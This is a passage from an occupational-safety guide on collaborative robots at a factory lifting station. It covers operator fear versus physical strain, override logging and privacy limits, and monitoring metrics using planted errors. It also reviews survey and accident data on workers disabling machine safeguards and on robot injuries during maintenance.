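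The display has to include bad news, because a screen that counts only days without an accident just promotes the robot. Even 600 safe handovers are compatible with an intolerable injury rate. How robots are presented also affects how dangerous people think they are. In a study of 1,150 people, Brauner and colleagues found that reading a favourable or an unfavourable newspaper article about cobots shifted ratings of the robots' risk, benefit and overall value. A cheerful briefing might therefore reduce operators' fear without making the arm any safer.

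**Gradual speed increases** have the best support, though it is indirect. People in the Turin and NIOSH experiments became more comfortable over time, but they experienced the speeds in random or varied order, so neither experiment compared a gradual increase with a sudden one. A factory might start a new operator at 0.5 m/s and offer another 0.1 m/s after each shift, up to the validated limit of 1.0 m/s (illustrative numbers). The operator should agree to each step and be able to reverse it immediately. Comfort should never be the reason for exceeding the validated limit, because people in the NIOSH study felt safe with a virtual arm that moved faster than the standards allow.

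**Reversible trials** are the natural remedy for attachment to a familiar setting. The operator tries a new setting for a shift, knowing that the old one will return automatically, and then chooses between them. The factory can also use these trials to test whether familiarity explains a preference. Suppose six operators start with a slow arm and six with a faster one, and both groups later try the other speed. If five of the six in each group prefer the speed they started with, familiarity is probably the cause. If ten of the 12 prefer the slow arm regardless of where they started, the preference is real and the factory should take it seriously.

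**Showing the time lost to delay** may do less than managers hope, given how little people adjusted their criterion in response to rewards in the laboratory. It can also put pressure on operators if the display shows one operator's lost time to everyone on the line. The lost time is still worth calculating because it may be small. Halving the arm's speed at the lifting station loses about nine minutes a day, and some managers who see that figure will accept the loss for the sake of the operator's peace of mind.

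### Separating fear from strain

Operators can press a button labelled "too fast" for very different reasons. The arm's movements can startle someone who has plenty of time to do the work, while its pace can exhaust someone who isn't afraid of it. Fear often fades with practice, but a sore shoulder gets worse, so a factory that treats every complaint as nervousness will tell injured operators to get used to the speed.

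| What the operator says | What practice is likely to do | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "It startles me" | Often reduces it | Start slowly, show the next movement, and let the operator trigger it |
| "I can't keep up" | Helps only while the task is new | Let the arm wait for the operator |
| "My shoulder hurts" | Makes it worse | Move the handover point or share out the lifts |
| "It nearly caught my sleeve" | May hide the danger | Stop using that path until the integrator has checked it |

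If an operator can't keep up, the arm can move quickly and then wait instead of slowing down, as it did in the experiment with coloured tiles.

Sensors are a poor way to sort these complaints. Lutin and colleagues found that skin conductance predicted how stressed people felt, but none of their physiological measures predicted workload. Asking "Did the arm startle you today?" and "Could you keep up without hurrying?" at the start of a break would be cheaper and more informative. An operator who was startled but could keep up may need only a few more shifts at a gentle speed. If the operator was calm but had to hurry, the pace is too high, and more practice won't fix that.

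## Reviewing overrides once the workstation is running

Once the lifting station is in daily production, parts change, engineers update the software and new operators arrive. A workstation that passed its pre-launch tests can therefore get worse without anyone noticing. To catch this, operators tell the next shift about any temporary changes at every handover, a small group reviews the overrides each month, and the integrator compares the station with its validated state at least once a year. The group should include an operator, the safety engineer and someone who can change the planner. There seems to be little research on such routines, so a factory should expect to adjust its own routine.

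### What to record

An override record should let someone who wasn't there understand what happened. The entry below is illustrative.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Role | Operator, lifting station |
| Goal changed | Posture weight, from 1 to 1.6 |
| Reason | "Part too high", chosen from a short list |
| Robot's state | Holding a 3 kg part, planner version 12 |
| Result | Part arrives lower, 3 seconds more per part |
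| Expiry | End of shift |

The station can fill in everything except the reason. The listed reasons should describe the robot's behaviour ("part too high"), not the operator's health ("sore shoulder"). Giving a reason for a stop should be optional, because operators who have to explain their stops will stop the robot less often.

Accident records show why it matters to record the robot's state. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, read the short descriptions in 1,076 claims. They could not tell whether the robot had been in a cage in 55% of the claims, or whether it had power in a third. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of 77 severe robot accidents in the United States, calls for more structured and detailed accident descriptions.

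The Slovenian company already logs the cobot's error messages. According to EU-OSHA, the arm sometimes stopped for no apparent reason in the early days, and the engineers have since learned to avoid or explain most of these malfunctions. But an error log doesn't record why a person stepped in when the robot reported no fault.

### Keeping the record from becoming surveillance

A supervisor could use the same record to count how often each operator interferes with the robot. Leaving out names does not prevent this at a station with one operator at a time, because anyone with the shift rota can work out who was working. For the same reason, the record is still personal data under EU law. Guertler and colleagues list the use of operators' data without their consent among the risks of cobots. But requiring consent gives employees little protection, since few feel free to refuse their employer.

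Limits on who sees the data, and for what purpose, protect operators better. The factory could agree on these with workers' representatives:

- The supervisor sees the current settings and monthly totals, but no individual entries.
- Nobody uses the record for appraisals, pay or discipline.
- The station deletes individual entries after three months, apart from any log that the law requires.
- Operators see their own strain and load. If someone exceeds the agreed maximum, only the safety engineer learns who it is.

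The Slovenian cobot avoids the problem because it stores no personal data, and the company doesn't record operators' preferred desk heights either. A station that stores each person's handover height loses this advantage.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 1,000 cycles | Overrides ÷ cycles × 1,000, with stops, other action overrides and objective overrides counted separately | One objective override may replace hundreds of action overrides |
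| Share of overrides that were warranted | Overrides a reviewer considers justified ÷ overrides reviewed | Problems that nobody corrected |
| Time to reverse a bad change | Time from the change taking effect to its removal | Bad changes that nobody has noticed yet |
| Strain and load by worker | Minutes per shift at a RULA score of 5 or more, and load relative to capacity | Pain that the scores don't capture |
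| Drift of the weights | Today's default weights minus the validated ones | Software updates that change what a weight does |

Suppose a wrong weight takes effect at part 100 and someone corrects it at part 340. At 44.3 seconds per part, the error lasts almost three hours. The group should review the longest delay before correction as well as the average, because one bad change that lasts a week can do more harm than 20 that last a minute each.

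The reviewer who judges whether an override was warranted should not know what happened afterwards. If an operator stops the arm because a part looks loose, the stop seems wise if the part then falls and needless if an engineer finds it firmly gripped. But the operator didn't know which would happen when pressing the button. The reviewer should therefore see a replay that ends just before the override. Some replays should come from cycles without an override, so the reviewer can't assume every replay contains a problem. Replays often need to show only the positions of the arm and the part, in which case the operator doesn't have to be filmed.

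Some overrides need no such judgement. If an operator lowers a part to ease their shoulder and nobody else is affected, a reviewer knows no better than the operator whether the change helps.

### A month in which overrides fall

In this illustrative month, the station handles 650 parts a day, or 3,250 a week. The group counts corrections of clear errors, such as parts that arrive at an awkward angle or rejected parts on their way to the pallet. It also plants 30 errors in the first week and 30 in the fourth, and excludes operators' responses to these from the count.

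| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 130 (40 per 1,000 cycles) | 39 (12 per 1,000 cycles) |
| Warranted, according to the reviewer | 78 (60%) | 30 (77%) |
| Planted errors that operators caught | 24 of 30 (80%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Minutes per shift at RULA 5 or more | 40 | 48 |
| Longest time to reverse a bad change | 25 minutes | 3 hours |
| Default posture weight | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Corrections fell by 70%, and a larger share of them were warranted. A supervisor might conclude that the robot had improved and that operators had stopped fussing. The planted errors make this doubtful. If operators notice real errors about as often as planted ones, the group can estimate how many real errors there were:

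real errors = warranted corrections ÷ share of planted errors caught.

This gives 78 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 98 errors in week 1 and 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 in week 4. The robot improved, perhaps because of a software update in week 2, but by much less than 70%. The number of errors operators missed rose from about 20 to 30.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 30 planted errors. The true catch rate in week 4 could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%, which would mean between 44 and 94 real errors. The group therefore can't be sure that the robot improved at all, but can be fairly confident that operators were catching a smaller share of errors, since the drop of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 23 points.

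The other figures also suggest that operators were giving up. They spent more time in poor postures and took longer to reverse a bad change. The rise in the share of warranted corrections fits this too, because people who are tired of correcting a robot may still correct its worst errors.

The station can count some errors itself instead of estimating them. For example, it can compare the height of every part with the height the operator stored. Planted errors are most useful for mistakes that only a person can recognise.

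### Asking operators why they stopped

The figures don't show why operators gave up. They may have found that the robot went back to its old behaviour, that the supervisor kept cancelling their changes, or that the menu took too long to be worth using. An interviewer can ask, "When did you last want to change something but leave it as it was?" and "What happened the last time you changed a setting?" Operators who can't think of anything they wanted to change are probably content, but those who describe several failed attempts have given up.

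*Designing Interaction Interface for Supportive Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) is a small precedent for involving operators. Researchers held workshops and feedback interviews with two or three employees at a time at a Dutch gear maker, and the employees helped to choose the robot's task and its controls. A contact person from the company recruited the participants and attended every session. That may do little harm when people are sketching ideas for a robot, but in an override review, operators are unlikely to criticise a supervisor in front of someone who might repeat it.

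If operators have given up, more training in spotting errors will not help much. The factory has to make corrections quicker or longer-lasting, then repeat the planted errors to see whether the catch rate recovers. If the interviews instead point to excessive caution in the first week, the gradual, reversible remedies for that caution are a better response.

### Handovers and expiry dates

At the end of a shift, the screen should list the changes still in force, the reason for each change and when the change expires. The incoming operator reviews the list while the arm is stationary. The Slovenian company tells operators about minor modifications immediately after making them, but operators should know about a change to a planner before the first part arrives.

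Temporary changes need an expiry date because people forget them. Renewing a change should be easy, but a change that has been renewed three times should go to the monthly review. By then it is no longer temporary, and either the default is wrong or something needs repair.

When an operator makes a change because of a hazard, such as taking a path out of use, that change should stay in force until the integrator has checked the hazard, however many shifts that takes.

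### When small changes add up

The integrator should compare the station with its validated state rather than with last month's settings. Suppose the validated gap between the gripper and a steel post is 12 cm, and a hand needs at least 10 cm to avoid being crushed. A new gripper, a shifted bench and a longer part each reduce the gap by 1 cm. Comparing each change only with the previous state shows a difference of 1 cm, but the gap is now 9 cm, which is below the minimum.

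Operators can move settings within their validated ranges as often as they like. The station needs a new risk assessment when:

- a setting, or a combination of settings, leaves the range that the integrator validated
- the gripper, the parts, the layout or the safety software changes in a way the assessment did not cover
- a near miss or an operator's report reveals a hazard that is missing from the assessment
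- someone starts work whose needs the assessment did not consider, such as an operator who works seated.

The Slovenian company repeats its risk assessment regularly, but it plans to cut the special inspections of its first cobot to the necessary minimum now that the installation has succeeded. This is reasonable for an arm with fixed movements. A planner that learns from its operators can move away from the tested settings without an engineer changing them, so its inspections should continue.

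### Disabled safeguards are a sign of poor design

People sometimes disable a machine's safeguards. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed 940 people, mostly safety specialists, for Germany's accident insurers (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006). The respondents estimated that just under 37% of safeguards on metalworking machines were disabled permanently or some of the time. About 43% of the reasons they gave concerned saving time, pressure to perform or raising output. Of the affected machines that inspectors examined, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery was not the main cause.

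The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) ran a newer survey from 2020 to 2022, reported in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. Its 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had disabled safeguards, including 10% where this was permanent. The newer survey counted machines in all sectors, while the older one counted safeguards in metalworking, so the results don't show a fall from 37%. In the wood and metal industries, the newer estimate was 39.6%. Both surveys rest on people's impressions, and the newer one recruited partly through trade fairs and social media.

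Respondents to the newer survey most often said that people disable safeguards for fault clearance (63%), followed by setup (52%) and repair (51%). Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, explains that the usual cause is a protective concept that does not fit how people have to operate the machine. Workers have a strong incentive to disable a safeguard that makes it difficult or impossible to clear a jam.

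Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a disabled safeguard. DGUV found disabled safeguards on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The rate of resulting accidents was also about twice as high where managers tolerated it. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because companies that tolerate disabled safeguards may neglect safety in other ways. Workers' sense of danger offers little protection, because most people who work at such machines know about the disabled safeguard but few feel at greater risk, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021).

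If someone disables a safeguard at the lifting station, the supervisor should stop the station until the safeguard works again, then ask which task it obstructed. The integrator can usually provide a safe way to do that task, such as a slow mode for clearing jams. If the supervisor punishes the operator but the safeguard still obstructs the task, people mainly learn to hide their overrides.

### The dangerous phases of work

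Accident data also link robot deaths to faults and repairs. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, and the records mention maintenance in 24 of them. Of the 17 that describe the maintenance, 12 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. *산업용 로봇 재해사례 분석을 통한 안전성 향상 및 제도 개선 방안 연구*, a study of industrial robot accidents in South Korea, counts 28 deaths since 2008, 19 of them during repair, inspection or cleaning. It attributes 27 of the 28 to inadequate measures for keeping people away from the robot.

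Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 Korean accidents and found that 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The accidents classed as operation involved irregular tasks, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

In Germany, Umbreit (2021) reports in *Industrierobotik* that more than three-quarters of accidents at industrial robots happen during fault clearance. This may be an overstatement, because an earlier breakdown of 52 serious accidents puts 77% in a single category that combines normal production with faults (Umbreit, 2019, in *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*).

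None of these figures is adjusted for the time people spend on each task. If maintenance and fault clearance took up 5% of the hours people spend around a robot and caused half the accidents (illustrative figures), an hour of that work would be 19 times as dangerous as an hour of any other work around the robot.

Most of the robots in Layne's data appear to have been traditional industrial ones, so cobots may have a different pattern. The Ohio claims don't settle whether they do, because Suresh and colleagues class three-quarters of the claims as collaborative but use the word broadly, for applications such as welding and material handling. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and 85% were for medical care only or at most seven days off work. About a fifth involved overexertion, such as from loading parts, which is a good reason for the monthly review to track strain as closely as collisions.

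### Training for the rare event

The Slovenian company's Production Line Adjusters clear malfunctions, which is one of the most dangerous parts of robot work. Their training should concentrate on this task, and the monthly review should count unplanned stops, since every stop may send someone towards the arm. The company has also changed its process so that production can continue when the cobot stops, which should reduce the pressure to clear a fault quickly.

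Operators also need practice because they rarely use their training when the robot is reliable. Once a month, each operator could spend 15 minutes stopping the arm in mid-lift, moving it off a dummy hand, clearing a staged jam and cancelling a wrong setting. The factory should count this as working time and leave it out of the output figures.

Temporary workers need the same practice before their first shift. In the Ohio data, 98 of the 1,076 claims, or 9%, came from agency workers in manufacturing. A new agency worker may have missed the last monthly session and every handover since.
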